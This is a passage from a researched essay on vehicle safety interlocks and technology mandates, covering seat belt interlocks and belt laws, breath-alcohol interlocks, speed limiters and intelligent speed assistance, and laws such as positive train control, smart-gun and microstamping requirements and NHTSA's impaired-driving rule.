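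Poor design made things worse. Only 31% of drivers interviewed in 1975 called the shoulder belt comfortable. The interlock also prevented drivers from idling the engine or moving the car a few feet without a belt, so even careful people had a reason to dislike it. General Motors later found that about 70% of motorists buckle up some time after starting the car, so a lock on the starter required the belt before most people would have put it on. A lock on the gearshift would avoid part of this problem. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* describes a later trial of such a lock with 32 Maryland volunteers who had recently been ticketed for driving unbelted, and reports that it could be effective.

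But better engineering does not seem to remove the objection. For the 2004 review, NHTSA interviewed people who didn't always wear belts and held focus groups with people who did. Over 85% thought a gearshift interlock would be effective, but fewer than half found it acceptable. Among the small group who rarely or never wore belts, 71% found it unacceptable.

The number of people affected probably mattered as much as the strength of their feelings. In the early 1970s only 12 to 15% of people wore belts, so the interlock interrupted most drivers every time they started the car. Habitual belt wearers hardly noticed it when it worked. Drivers who usually wore both belts approved of it by 54% to 41%, while those who usually wore neither disapproved by 87% to 9%. Congress might have received far fewer letters if nearly everyone had usually worn both belts.

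Unfamiliarity with the benefits of seat belts is a weaker explanation. Marist Poll's *Time Machine* cites a 1985 study in which 86% of Americans believed that belts saved lives but only 41% wore them.

### The success of belt laws

Ten years after the repeal, states began using fines to raise belt use, which NHTSA had tried and failed to do with the interlock. New York made belt use compulsory in December 1984, and 42 states and the District of Columbia had such laws by 1992. Observed belt use rose from 14% in 1984 to 62% in 1992 and 75% in 2002. It had reached about 92% in the front seats by 2022.

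Carmakers helped to pass state seat belt laws because they wanted to avoid having to install air bags or automatic belts. In 1984 the Transportation Secretary, Elizabeth Dole, issued a rule that would phase in this equipment unless states covering two-thirds of the population adopted belt laws by 1989. The industry created a group to lobby the states. The campaign missed the target, so manufacturers had to install the equipment anyway, but the belt laws remained.

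Police enforcement made a visible difference to belt use. In 2002, belt use was 80% in states where officers could stop a driver just for being unbelted and 69% in the others, nearly all of which allowed a ticket only after a stop for something else. It was also about six percentage points higher in states with fines and costs of at least $30 than in states with smaller ones. States differ in many other ways, which may explain part of these gaps. But belt use had stayed low through years of advertising and then more than quadrupled in the eight years after the first law, an increase that is hard to attribute to anything but the laws.

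This counts against Cheng's argument that structure works better than punishment for small offences that police seldom catch. But unbelted drivers are unusually easy to catch because an officer can see them from the kerb, and publicised campaigns made the risk of a ticket seem higher. Fines would probably have done less to deter an offence nobody can see.

Seat belt laws lasted even though respondents to a 1978 survey preferred automatic crash protection by two to one over measures that forced people to buckle up, a category that included both belt laws and the interlock. Their survival also weakens the view that Americans would not tolerate compulsion. Under a belt law, a driver can still move the car up the driveway unbelted or ignore the law in an emergency, and a faulty sensor never strands anyone. States adopted the laws one at a time, so opponents never had a single federal rule to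 attack, and as more people wore belts, fewer had a grievance.

NHTSA became more cautious. Mashaw and Harfst (2017) interpret its later, more accommodating style as an adaptation to a legal culture that distrusts coercive rules made in advance. The National Academies committee that conducted the 2004 review saw no compelling need to lift the ban on requiring interlocks. It suggested considering them only for high-risk groups such as teenagers and drunk drivers, for whom most states were already using interlocks.

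### Breath tests for convicted drivers

A breath-alcohol interlock connects a breath tester to the car's starter. The driver blows into a handset before each trip, and the car starts only if the estimated blood alcohol is below a set level. *Court Procedures for Handling Intoxicated Drivers*, a 2001 review, gives that level as 0.025%, under a third of the 0.08% at which driving is generally a crime in American states. A court or licensing agency orders the device after a conviction, usually for a fixed period and often as a condition of driving legally again.

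A driver could easily get around the start test by having a sober friend take it or by drinking afterwards, so devices also require breath samples at irregular intervals during the trip. If the driver fails or misses a retest, the engine keeps running, because stopping it in traffic would be dangerous. The device logs the failed or missed test and may also set off the horn or lights until the driver pulls over.

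Owners of 1974 cars could disconnect the seat-belt interlock without anyone checking or penalising them. The breath-test interlock differs mainly in keeping a log, which records every test, every refusal and signs of tampering, such as a loss of power. The driver has to bring the car in regularly so that a technician can calibrate the device and download the data for the authorities. A driver who tampers with the device risks having to keep it for longer, losing their licence or going to jail.

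The interlock works fairly well while it is in the car. The 2001 review found that it reduced repeat drunk driving by 50 to 90%, and *Motor Vehicle Safety*, a review from 2025, found a 15 to 69% reduction in re-arrests. The ranges are wide partly because the studies compared different groups. Offenders who agree to an interlock may be more determined to stay out of trouble than those who refuse one, which would make the device look more effective than it is. Re-arrest figures also leave out anyone who drives drunk in another car and isn't caught.

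The benefit seems to end when the interlock is removed. According to the 2001 review, the risk then returns to that of offenders who never had one. The interlock prevents drunk trips in one car but does not treat the drinking problem behind them, which is a reason to combine it with treatment or to keep it in place until the driver has logged a long run of clean tests.

A more serious limitation is that many offenders never get the device. In 2001, when about 80% of states had laws allowing interlocks, fewer than 10% of offenders took one when they could choose a suspended licence instead. Most apparently preferred to drive while suspended. If all offenders are equally likely to reoffend, and a tenth of them fit a device that cuts their repeat offences by 70%, total repeat offences fall by only 7%. That figure for 2001 is old and describes people who had a choice, so we can't use it to estimate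 how many offenders obey an order today. Drivers who are ordered to fit an interlock can still avoid it by saying they have no car or by driving someone else's.

States responded by making interlocks harder to avoid. Some began to require them for first offenders as well as repeat offenders. By 2011, according to *Preventing Impaired Driving Opportunities and Problems*, Arizona and Colorado were among the states that required interlocks for all convicted offenders, while California and Florida did not. New York's 2010 law covers every vehicle that a convicted drunk driver owns or operates. Police still have to enforce these orders. *Using Rural–Urban Continuum Codes (RUCCS) to Examine Alcohol-Related Motor Vehicle Crash Injury* found that interlock violations made up a smaller share of alcohol citations in the New York counties with more alcohol-related injuries. The researchers could not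 tell whether police in rural areas were missing violations or drivers there were complying better.

The 2025 review describes two studies of whether these laws reduce fatal crashes. Kaufman and Wiebe found that interlock laws were associated with 15% fewer deaths in alcohol-related crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that laws covering all offenders were associated with 26% fewer fatal crashes involving drunk drivers, and laws covering only repeat offenders with 9% fewer. If the laws prevent fatal crashes, broader laws should prevent more of them, so the difference supports a causal link.

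The true effect of the devices is probably well below 26%, however, though there is little reason to think it is zero. Most drivers in fatal alcohol-related crashes have never had a drunk-driving conviction, according to *Latest Approaches to Preventing Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism*, and an interlock can't stop someone whom no court has ordered to install it. Even if half of those drivers had a previous conviction, interlocks would have to prevent more than half of their crashes to cut the total by 26%, and many offenders avoid the device or have already finished their term with it. The laws may also deter people who have never been convicted, because an interlock is expensive and embarrassing, or the states that passed them may have been cracking down on drunk driving in other ways at the same time.

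### Does an unpopular target make an interlock last?

Breath interlocks have fared better politically than seat belt interlocks, and the lack of public sympathy for drunk drivers explains this well. Most voters never expect to use a breath interlock, and those who have to use one are in a poor position to complain. No breath interlock law has met anything like the 1974 reaction against seat belt interlocks, and states have kept extending theirs. Another possible explanation for the different fates of the two devices is that the authorities monitor drunk drivers.

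But other differences between the two interlocks would explain the same result. Drunk drivers endanger other people, while unbelted drivers mostly endanger themselves. The court order for a breath interlock is temporary, and it lets offenders keep driving when they might otherwise lose that right entirely. Buyers of 1974 cars got nothing they valued in return for putting up with the belt interlock. We can't tell from these cases which explanation is right, and public sympathy may matter less than whether drivers get something in return.

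Monitoring explains why fewer people defeat the device once it is in the car. It works only if an authority acts on what it learns, which some steamboat inspectors failed to do. Breath interlocks lose most of their effect because offenders avoid having them installed, and monitoring does nothing about that. A few American states have begun to copy the model with court-ordered speed limiters for dangerous drivers, and they will face the same problem.

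Putting a breath test in every new car would solve the installation problem and reach drivers with no convictions. These benefits are part of the case for the impairment detection that Congress has since ordered for new cars. But as with the 1974 seat belt interlock, most of the people it inconvenienced would have done nothing wrong. In the invented example of 10,000 attempts to start a car, ten of them by drunk drivers, the device wrongly stopped about twelve sober people for every drunk one it caught. Suppose instead that the drivers are convicted offenders and 500 of the 10,000 attempts are by drunk drivers. The same device would catch 400 of them and wrongly stop 95 sober ones, or about one for every four it caught.

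## Speed governors from 1923 to today

Unlike a breath-alcohol interlock, which acts mainly before the car moves, a speed governor acts during the trip, when a mistake can slow a car in the middle of traffic. The simplest kind has one fixed top speed. In a modern truck, it is a setting in the engine's computer, which cuts back the fuel once the truck reaches, say, 90 km/h. The computer needs only the truck's speed, so it seldom makes a mistake, but a fixed limit doesn't stop the driver from passing a school at 90 km/h.

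A device can enforce a local speed limit, such as one outside a school, only if it can identify that limit. Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) does this by reading road signs with a camera, looking up the car's position on a digital map, or both. It then warns the driver or limits the engine's power. ISA is far more useful than a fixed governor, but there are many more ways it can get the limit wrong. Leaves can cover a sign, a map can be out of date, and satellite positioning can place the car on a neighboring road.

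### The Cincinnati vote

The first big public fight over speed governors was about fixed ones. By the early 1920s cars were killing about a hundred people a year in Cincinnati, and drivers mostly ignored the city's speed limits, which in 1917 were 8 mph in the business district and 15 mph on residential streets. In June 1922 a committee led by a lawyer, Eli Frankenstein, began collecting signatures for an ordinance that would require every car operating in the city to have a governor limiting it to 25 mph. Voters rejected the ordinance in 1923 by 92,427 to 14,012, according to Cincinnati Magazine.

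The supporters spent $1,392.66, all of it from Walter Pentlarge, who ran a company that made barrel bungs. Pentlarge had hit a four-year-old boy with his car in 1915. The opponents raised $7,365.50 from 2,200 donors, including some large companies, and bought full-page advertisements, while the supporters could afford only quarter pages. The Chamber of Commerce, the Academy of Medicine and the Central Labor Council joined the opposition.

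Supporters told voters that the ordinance might save their lives or their children's. Opponents predicted lower property values and higher insurance rates, and Congressman Alfred Allen expected the courts to reject the ordinance as unreasonable. Opponents also pointed out that a governor that acts on the engine does nothing when a driver coasts downhill in neutral. Their most effective argument was probably that the ordinance would in effect keep visitors' cars out of Cincinnati, because no other city required governors.

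Money alone can't explain a defeat by 87% to 13%, and the number of donors, 2,200, is itself a sign that many people disliked the idea. The ordinance also offered less than its supporters implied, because a car governed at 25 mph could still have gone three times as fast as the 1917 downtown limit. Cincinnati had 103 motor deaths in the year of the vote, 157 in 1929 and 201 in 1934, but traffic was growing quickly, so these totals are weak evidence of how many people the governor would have saved.

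### Limiters on trucks and buses

Governors were much easier to mandate on heavy vehicles. A 1992 European directive required them on trucks over 12 tonnes, set to 90 km/h, and on buses over 10 tonnes, set to 100 km/h. The reason, according to the European Commission (2025), is that an engine strong enough to pull a loaded truck up a hill can drive it much too fast on the flat. In 2002 the European Union extended the rule to trucks over 3.5 tonnes and to smaller buses.

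The evidence that European limiters reduced crashes is weaker than their long use would suggest. In 2001 the European Commission reported "substantial evidence" of better safety and less pollution, according to the International Energy Agency's *Installation and use of speed limitation devices* (2001). A later evaluation that the Commission paid for, Transport & Mobility Leuven's *Evaluation study on Speed Limitation Devices* (2013), found no clear effect on speeds or crash risk in the historical data, mainly because there was so little of it. The study instead modelled the effect, using assumed speeds for heavy vehicles with and without limiters and known relationships between speed and crashes. It estimated that limiters reduced fatal motorway crashes involving heavy vehicles by 9% and saved about 50 lives a year. This estimate is plausible, but it depends on the assumption that limiters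 lower speeds, which the historical data had not confirmed.

Ontario has better data. Since January 2009, the province has required most large trucks built after 1994 to have their limiters set to 105 km/h. *Evaluation of Ontario's Speed Limiter Program for Large Trucks* (Plonka, Byrne and colleagues, 2018) compared police crash reports from 2006 to 2008 with those from 2010 to 2012. Among drivers judged to be at fault in crashes on 100 km/h highways, the proportion whose fault was speeding fell by 72.7% for truck drivers and by 29.7% for other drivers. If the truck drivers' proportion had fallen by only 29.7%, it would have ended up about two and a half times as high as it did.

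The Ontario Trucking Association's *MTO Study*, the industry's announcement, reported this as a 73% fall in speed-related collisions. But the ministry had measured the proportion of at-fault truck drivers recorded as speeding, not the number of crashes. That proportion can fall because fewer truckers speed, because more of them make other mistakes, or because police who know that trucks have limiters are less likely to blame speed.

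The ministry also looked at 80 km/h roads, in case drivers were making up lost time there. Instead, it found a drop similar to the one on highways, though just short of statistical significance. A limiter set to 105 km/h does nothing about a truck doing 95 on an 80 km/h road, so something else may also have been changing how truckers drove or how police wrote up their crashes. A comparison with commercial vehicles that didn't need limiters would have helped to settle this, but there were too few crashes to make one. I'd guess that the limiters did reduce speeding crashes, but by less than the headline figure.

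Opponents had also warned that cars would run into the back of slower trucks. The evaluation did not support this. About 10% of the large trucks in crashes had been struck from behind, both before and after the law.

Tampering was a bigger problem in Ontario than in the European evaluation, whose interviewees did not regard fraud as a concern. For a year from August 2014, Ontario officers used laser speed guns to catch trucks going faster than 105 km/h, then plugged a reader into each truck's engine computer. In 48.2% of these trucks, the reader showed the legally required setting of 105 km/h. Some may have been going downhill, where a truck can exceed the speed set on its limiter. But the ministry concluded that some drivers were altering other engine settings, which the reader did not display, so that their trucks appeared to comply. The figure covers only trucks caught speeding, so it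 doesn't measure how common tampering was among all trucks.

Ontario had partly anticipated this by letting officers assume that any truck travelling at 115 km/h or more has no working limiter, whatever its computer shows. Refusing to let an officer read the computer is also an offence. Fines range from $250 to $20,000, but the usual fine is $390.

### Why fleets accepted what drivers refused

Ontario's trucking industry largely supported the bill. Heavy Duty Trucking (2007) reported that the government was adopting a proposal the Ontario Trucking Association had made almost two years earlier, and Transport Canada named the provincial and national trucking associations as the bill's main supporters.

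The best explanation is that the person who chooses the limiter in a large fleet doesn't have to drive with it. The company pays for fuel and crashes, so it has good reason to want its employees to slow down. Many large fleets were limiting their trucks before the law required it. In Cincinnati, by contrast, voters were often deciding whether to put governors on their own cars. A general mandate for American cars now would also affect many voters' own driving. In a 2024 telephone survey by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, half of drivers admitted to having gone 15 mph over the limit on a freeway in the past month.

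A company that limits its own trucks may lose business to faster rivals, but a law that limits everyone's trucks removes that disadvantage. The Leuven evaluation gave this level playing field as the main argument for keeping European rules on commercial vehicle speed. The rules added little cost, since electronically controlled truck engines had included a speed-limiting function since the early 1990s and owners only had to set it. Inspectors already check trucks at the roadside and in yearly tests, so the authorities didn't need a new system to enforce the rules.

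The trucks with suspiciously correct settings suggest, however, that many drivers disagreed. Someone who owns and drives a single truck also has less to gain from a speed governor than a fleet manager does.

Industry support was not enough in the United States either. The American Trucking Associations petitioned for a national requirement in 2006, and a decade later NHTSA proposed one for new vehicles above about 11.8 tonnes, without settling on a speed. Federal regulators withdrew the proposal in 2025. One difficulty was that speed limits vary across the country. When Ontario was preparing its law, 23 states had legal truck speeds above 105 km/h, according to another Transport Canada study. A limiter set to that speed would have kept trucks below the legal limit in those states, whereas the speed governor proposed in Cincinnati would have stopped only drivers who were breaking the city's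 limits.

### Intelligent speed assistance in every new European car

The European Union has required ISA in new car models since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024. In return for covering private drivers, it settled for a much weaker constraint than the one on trucks. The technical rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), require the car to show the speed limit when the driver exceeds it, and let the manufacturer choose among four responses:

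- a flashing visual warning, followed by a sound if the driver keeps speeding
- the same visual warning, followed by a vibrating or stiffer accelerator pedal
- a stiffer pedal alone, which pushes back against the driver's foot
- speed control, which reduces engine power to bring the car down to the limit.

The sound starts after three seconds if the car is at least 30% over the limit, and after about six seconds if it is only just over. The rule limits the sound to five seconds to avoid annoying drivers. It normally doesn't return until the car has dropped below the limit or entered a slower zone, so someone who holds a steady 20 km/h over the limit hears only one short warning. That warning is shorter than the eight-second belt buzzer that had so little effect in the United States, although the ISA sound does return each time the driver starts speeding again.

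Drivers can override even the strongest option, speed control, by pressing harder on the accelerator, and the manufacturer may not require them to press it all the way down. The override lasts until the car slows to the limit, the limit drops, or the driver takes a foot off the accelerator for more than six seconds.

Drivers can also turn ISA off entirely, but it must come back on every time the car starts. Owners of 1974 cars, by contrast, could disconnect the belt interlock once and never deal with it again. Manufacturers must also protect ISA against simple tampering, and inspectors must be able to check that it works.

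The rule also addresses Rich's worry about hidden trackers. Unless other vehicle rules require it, ISA may not continuously record speeding, or store or send data about particular incidents, beyond what the system needs to function.

Safety campaigners were disappointed with the sound option. Jost (2022) writes that ISA stayed in the law despite strong pressure from industry, but calls the detailed rules an "unsatisfactory compromise". Tests for the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, had found that audible warnings irritated drivers, who would probably switch them off. In comments on the draft rule, ETSC cited a survey by the carmakers' association in which drivers were 90% likely to switch off a system with acoustic warnings. ETSC wanted to remove the sound option and require several steps to turn ISA off. The Commission kept the sound option and did not require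 the extra steps.

### A pass mark that hides mistakes

To be approved, an ISA system must identify the correct limit for at least 90% of the total distance in a road test, and for at least 80% of the distance on each of urban streets, other ordinary roads, and motorways. The requirement covers only undamaged, clearly visible signs in decent weather.

Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests vehicles and rates them for insurers, published results in June 2026 that show how much this measure can miss. Its testers drove three cars for just over 4,500 miles. They scored each car by distance, as the European test does, and by event, meaning whether it showed the right limit each time the limit changed (Awan, 2026, *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*). Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* gives results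 for all three cars.

| Car | Correct by distance | Correct at changes of limit |
|---|---|---|
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |

The MG cleared the European threshold while getting about one change in four wrong. This is possible because the threshold measures the share of the distance over which the car has the limit right. Suppose a 100 km test has 80 km on a motorway with a single limit and 20 km in towns where the limit changes 19 times. Counting the motorway's limit, the car has to get 20 changes right. If it misses five, all in the towns, and each mistake lasts 600 metres before the next sign corrects it, the car is wrong for 3 km. It scores 97% overall and 85% in the towns, and passes on both counts despite getting a quarter of the changes wrong.

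Drivers notice changes in the speed limit shown. A chime on entering a village where the car has misread the sign is annoying straight away, while nobody gives the car credit for showing the right limit throughout half an hour on a motorway. The short stretches where mistakes lose so few points are also often in towns, where there are pedestrians.

Counting events also hides the size of each error, because a reading that is off by 10 mph counts the same as one that is off by 50. Yousif Al-Ani, Thatcham's chief engineer for these systems, told Auto Express that the Tesla's errors were usually about 10 mph, while the BMW, which had the best score on both measures, was much further out when it was wrong. The direction of the error matters too, since a low reading causes false warnings and a high one leaves a speeding driver without a warning. All three cars sometimes displayed limits that don't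 exist in Britain, including 5 mph and 100 mph. When the cruise control follows the displayed limit, such a reading can make the car brake or accelerate sharply.

These results come from only three cars, all tested on British roads. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reports Thatcham's view that the three systems represent only about 10% of those in new cars. Still, the gap between the measures appeared in all three cars, and the arithmetic suggests it would appear in most others.

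Euro NCAP, the independent body that rates the safety of European cars, has begun to respond. Its draft test, *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance* (2024), awards points for accuracy above 80% by distance and separate points for accuracy above 80% by event. On Thatcham's figures, the MG would miss the event points. The new test might influence what manufacturers build, but a poor rating doesn't keep a car off the market, and the legal test still measures accuracy only by distance.

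### Switched off or left on

Estimates of how many people turn ISA off vary widely. Which?, a British consumer organisation, surveyed 1,561 car owners in January 2025 and found that 46% of those with speed assistance switched it off at least some of the time. *Choosing a new vehicle*, a survey by the road safety charity Brake, found that 10.9% had ever switched it off. The gap may be mostly because Brake's figure includes the many drivers who have no such system to switch off. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) reports that 16% of more than 500 German truck drivers said they turned ISA off, while 56% said they turned off the system that keeps a truck in its lane.

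None of these surveys measured how much driving people do with ISA off, so we can't work out the loss from them. Someone who silences it once a month counts the same as someone who does so on every trip. Better figures should exist, because the European rule makes manufacturers report the share of time or distance driven with the system on and off, separately for each type of warning. National authorities had to pass combined figures to the Commission from July 2024. These could show whether drivers do reject the sound more often than the pedal.

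Thatcham says drivers switch the systems off because they are inaccurate, and some evidence supports this. MdynamiX's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2025), based on nearly 13,500 responses from European drivers, found that 30.7% turned off lane keeping, which they considered imprecise, while only 12.8% turned off adaptive cruise control, which they considered reliable. Cruise control also saves drivers effort, so reliability isn't the only difference. But the most common reason in the Which? survey for turning off speed assistance was that people felt they didn't need it, and better cameras won't change their minds. Some of them probably don't need it, but others are presumably the confident fast drivers for whom the rule exists.

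ISA seems to reduce speeding when drivers leave it on. IIHS's *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026), from an American research institute funded by insurers, summarises the main trials. The largest followed several thousand Swedish drivers for more than a year, and every type of ISA tested reduced speeding violations. In an American study, frequent speeders agreed to drive with a device that warned them at 8 mph over the limit, and they exceeded that threshold much less often while it was active. The Leuven evaluators, who modelled commercial vehicles, expected the largest safety gains from ISA that both informs the driver and acts on the vehicle.

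These trials measured speeding, not deaths, and volunteers who know their speed is being recorded may speed less than the average buyer. It is also early to look for an effect in European crash figures, because most cars on the road predate the 2024 deadline.

American regulators have no comparable rule for new cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) plans to rate intelligent speed assistance (ISA) systems, and its draft test checks that they turn back on each time the car starts. In a 2025 IIHS survey, more than 60% of American drivers said they would accept audible and visual warnings, and about half said they would accept a system that slowed the car.

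### Limiters for repeat speeders

Several American states are meanwhile trying a much stricter device on a much smaller group of drivers. Virginia's programme took effect first, and by November 2026 about 100 drivers there had received limiters after reckless driving convictions (Hurd, 2026, *States Are Forcing Speed-Limiter Devices on 'Super Speeders'*). The device connects to the car's computer, uses GPS and a map to find the local speed limit, and stops the driver from accelerating past it. It can't apply the brakes or shut off the engine.

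The override is meant for merging and emergencies. It allows 5 mph over the limit for 30 seconds, and drivers can use it twice each time they start the car. In 30 seconds, the car gains 220 feet on a vehicle travelling at the limit, which may be enough to finish a lane change. On a drive to a hospital at 60 mph, using it twice would save only about five seconds.

Because the override is so limited, map errors are much more serious than in a European car, where the driver can ignore the chime or press the pedal harder. Some Virginia users report that the device has placed them on the wrong road. Hurd gives the example of a car on a 65 mph highway that the device places on a parallel street with a 35 mph limit. Even with the override, the driver could then accelerate to only 40 mph, with traffic coming up behind at 65. A system that gets nine out of ten speed limit changes right might be tolerable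 if it only warned drivers, but it would be hard to defend if it controlled the engine and drivers could barely overrule it.

Offenders still tend to choose the limiter when the alternative is a licence that only lets them commute. Supporters argue that it is better than a suspension, which many drivers ignore, and cheaper than jail. The limiter has to go into every car the offender has permission to drive, though an offender could still avoid it by borrowing a car without telling anyone. Removing it or tampering with it can lead to jail, and at least one Virginia driver has already got into trouble for trying.

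Washington, New Mexico, Georgia and Maryland are setting up similar programmes without waiting for Virginia's results. Miletich's *Pritzker signs plan requiring speed control devices for reckless drivers* reports that Illinois enacted a law in June 2026 that requires a device after two offences within a year. New York's legislature approved limiters in May, and New York City expects to start using them in 2027, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Automatic Speed Enforcement*. Virginia's hundred drivers are too few to show whether limiters prevent crashes, but enough to measure how often the map is wrong. The other states would do well to get that number before they copy the override.

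## Laws that order a device before it exists

Working speed limiters were already on sale before Virginia required anyone to use one. But legislators sometimes require a device that nobody sells yet, hoping that the requirement will make somebody build it. Lawyers call this a technology-forcing law. The case for it is that manufacturers have little reason to develop a constraint their customers don't want, so they may never do so unless a law requires it. But engineers may fail to build the device, and then legislators have to relax the law or stop the sale of a product that people rely on.

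Laws that require a device before it exists usually take one of three forms. They set a date by which everyone must have the device, impose a duty that takes effect once somebody invents the device, or order an agency to write a technical standard.

### A deadline for the railways

In September 2008 a commuter train in Los Angeles passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The driver had been texting. Within weeks Congress ordered railways to install positive train control by the end of 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or the most poisonous chemicals. In this system, a computer on the locomotive tracks the train's position and receives signals and speed limits by radio. It continually calculates the train's stopping distance, warns the driver when the train must brake soon, and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't react.

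Amtrak, the national passenger railway, already had a version on part of its north-eastern line. Nobody had one that worked across the freight network, where companies run trains on each other's tracks and every locomotive has to work with every company's equipment. The railways also needed radio frequencies and thousands of antenna poles, and in 2013 the federal communications regulator delayed the poles' installation while it decided how to review their effect on historic and tribal sites.

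By 2015 most railways were going to miss the deadline. They warned that they would stop carrying passengers and toxic chemicals on the affected lines rather than break the law. That October Congress gave them until the end of 2018, with up to two more years for those that had made enough progress. The Federal Railroad Administration announced in late December 2020 that the system was running on all of the roughly 57,500 miles that required it. The freight companies said they had spent more than $10 billion, and commuter lines spent billions more.

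During the delay, in December 2017, an Amtrak train took a 30 mph curve in Washington state at almost 80 mph, and three people died. Accident investigators concluded that positive train control would have prevented the crash. But the railroad agency had estimated in 2010 that the system would cost about twenty times what its safety benefits were worth, so it is far from clear that the mandate was a good use of the money.

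The deadline did get the device built, though, five years late. It helped that only about forty railways had to comply and that none could move its tracks to another country. The system also corrects the mistakes of employees, who can't remove it from locomotives they don't own. The railways' threat to stop service shows the weakness of this kind of law, which is that Congress will nearly always extend a deadline when the companies in an essential industry miss it together.

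Carmakers may soon get similar relief. In 2024 NHTSA set a deadline of September 2029 for automatic emergency braking that passes a demanding new test, which includes detecting pedestrians. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reports that the agency proposed in November to move the deadline to September 2031 because the technology had progressed less than expected. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a safety group, called the delay unnecessary and pointed out that the same government is hurrying driverless cars onto the road, which depend on automatic braking.

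### A trigger that gave opponents a target

A trigger avoids an impossible deadline because the duty begins only when the device is available. New Jersey used one in its 2002 law on personalised handguns, which only an authorised user can fire. Such a gun might recognise a fingerprint, or a radio signal from a ring or watch. Supporters hoped these guns would prevent accidents involving children and be useless if stolen.

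New Jersey's law took effect in stages. It required the state attorney general to report regularly on whether personalised handguns were on sale, and they counted as on sale once one production model had been delivered to one dealer anywhere in the United States. Three years after the attorney general found that they were on sale, dealers in the state would be allowed to sell the public only personalised handguns.

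This gave gun owners who had no interest in the new product a strong reason to keep it out of every shop in the country. In 2014 a Maryland dealer said he would sell the Armatix iP1, a German pistol that worked only near a matching wristwatch. He received death threats and withdrew the offer within about a day. A California gun shop linked to the same pistol had faced a similar reaction and denied selling it. Later that year New Jersey's acting attorney general decided the iP1 did not meet the law's definition, since anybody could fire it if the watch was close enough.

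Smart guns faced obstacles besides the law's trigger provision. The iP1 was expensive and fired a small cartridge, and many gun owners doubted that electronics would work in an emergency. Hostility to smart guns also predates the law. Smith & Wesson lost many customers to a boycott after it promised the federal government in 2000 that it would, among other things, develop them. Still, the Maryland dealer's critics objected specifically to what his sale might set off in New Jersey, and the law's sponsor came to see the trigger provision as a mistake.

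New Jersey replaced the ban in 2019. Under the new law, once a state commission has approved a personalised handgun, each dealer must offer at least one approved model but can still sell ordinary guns. In 2023 an American company, Biofire, began taking orders for a pistol with fingerprint and face recognition. The timing fits the theory that the old law had discouraged sellers, although sensors had also improved a great deal by then.

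### Microstamping and the frozen pistol market

A 2007 California law required new models of semi-automatic pistol to stamp a microscopic code onto each cartridge case as they fired, usually with characters engraved on the tip of the firing pin. Police who found a cartridge case at a crime scene could then identify the gun without having it. The requirement would take effect only after the state certified that more than one manufacturer could use the technology free of patent restrictions.

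The inventor was willing to let the patent lapse, but the Calguns Foundation, a gun-rights group, paid a fee of a few hundred dollars to keep it in force. A lawsuit would have cost much more. The state finally issued its certificate in May 2013.

No manufacturer then produced a microstamping pistol for the Californian market, so the share fitted, in terms of the earlier calculation, was practically zero. Models already on the state's approved list could stay there if their design didn't change, so for about ten years dealers sold the public old designs while newer versions went on sale in other states. The mandate produced almost no microstamped cartridge cases, and it kept out improvements unrelated to microstamping.

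Manufacturers argued that the law was void because nobody could comply with it. California's Supreme Court rejected this in 2018, holding that courts could not strike down a statute merely because compliance was impossible. In March 2023, a federal judge blocked the requirement in a challenge based on the right to bear arms. The state did not ask to suspend that part of the order, and it began adding new models to its approved list again. California passed another microstamping law the same year. From January 2028, it would bar dealers from selling semi-automatic pistols without the feature, if the state first finds the technology workable.

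Gunmakers could keep selling their existing pistol models without microstamping, but railways had to install positive train control to keep running trains.

### An order to detect drunk drivers

Congress took this approach in Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, which became law on 15 November 2021. The section requires the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to write a safety standard under which new passenger cars must detect impaired drivers and "prevent or limit" the car's operation if a driver is impaired.

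The device can monitor how the person drives and identify whether they may be impaired, measure whether their blood alcohol is at or above the legal limit of 0.08%, or do both. It must work accurately and "passively", which NHTSA takes to mean without any direct action by the people in the car. This rules out the handset that convicted drivers blow into, the one type of alcohol detector with a long record of use in cars. Congress evidently wanted to spare sober drivers the daily nuisance that had turned people against the 1974 seat belt interlock.

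Developers are working on three main kinds of sensor:

- A breath sensor draws in air near the driver and estimates how much alcohol is in it. It has to separate the driver's breath from a drunk passenger's.
- A touch sensor, perhaps in the start button, shines light into the skin and estimates the alcohol in the tissue from the light that returns.
- A camera watches the driver's eyes and face, often in combination with data on how the car is drifting in its lane.

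The government and the car industry have been developing the breath and touch sensors together since 2008. According to NHTSA's latest report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), several states have put breath sensors into government cars for testing, but drivers have to direct a breath at them. No production car can passively detect whether a driver has reached 0.08%. Cameras are already common, but most are designed to detect drowsiness, inattention or sudden illness. NHTSA's January 2024 notice listed distinguishing between kinds of impairment as an unsolved problem. Drunk and tired drivers may both have drooping eyelids, for example, and it isn't obvious that the car should treat them the same way.

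The final rule was due by 15 November 2024. The law allows up to three more years, until November 2027, if NHTSA can't yet write a standard that meets the general requirements of vehicle safety law. Carmakers would get another two to three years to comply after a rule is issued. Congress also provided for the possibility that ten years would pass without a standard, according to NHTSA's *Bipartisan Infrastructure Law*, a summary of the agency's duties.

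So far NHTSA has published only an advance notice, which asks for information but does not propose a rule. It drew more than 3,000 comments. The law also requires the agency to report to Congress at least once a year to explain the delay. NHTSA sent the first report, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), a month after the missed deadline, and the second fourteen months later. In the second, the agency wrote that the findings had not materially changed, and it gave no date for a rule. *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), a column critical of the law, reports that NHTSA still had not formally proposed a rule in late October 2026.

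The rule is hard to write partly because NHTSA needs a test as well as a requirement, so that carmakers can tell beforehand whether a car will pass. NHTSA can't test every model with people whose blood alcohol level is exactly 0.08%, so it has built a prototype machine that imitates a drunk person's breath. The next step is to study how the inside of a real car affects the reading, but no production car has the sensors, and manufacturers have little reason to install unpopular sensors before a standard specifies what to build.

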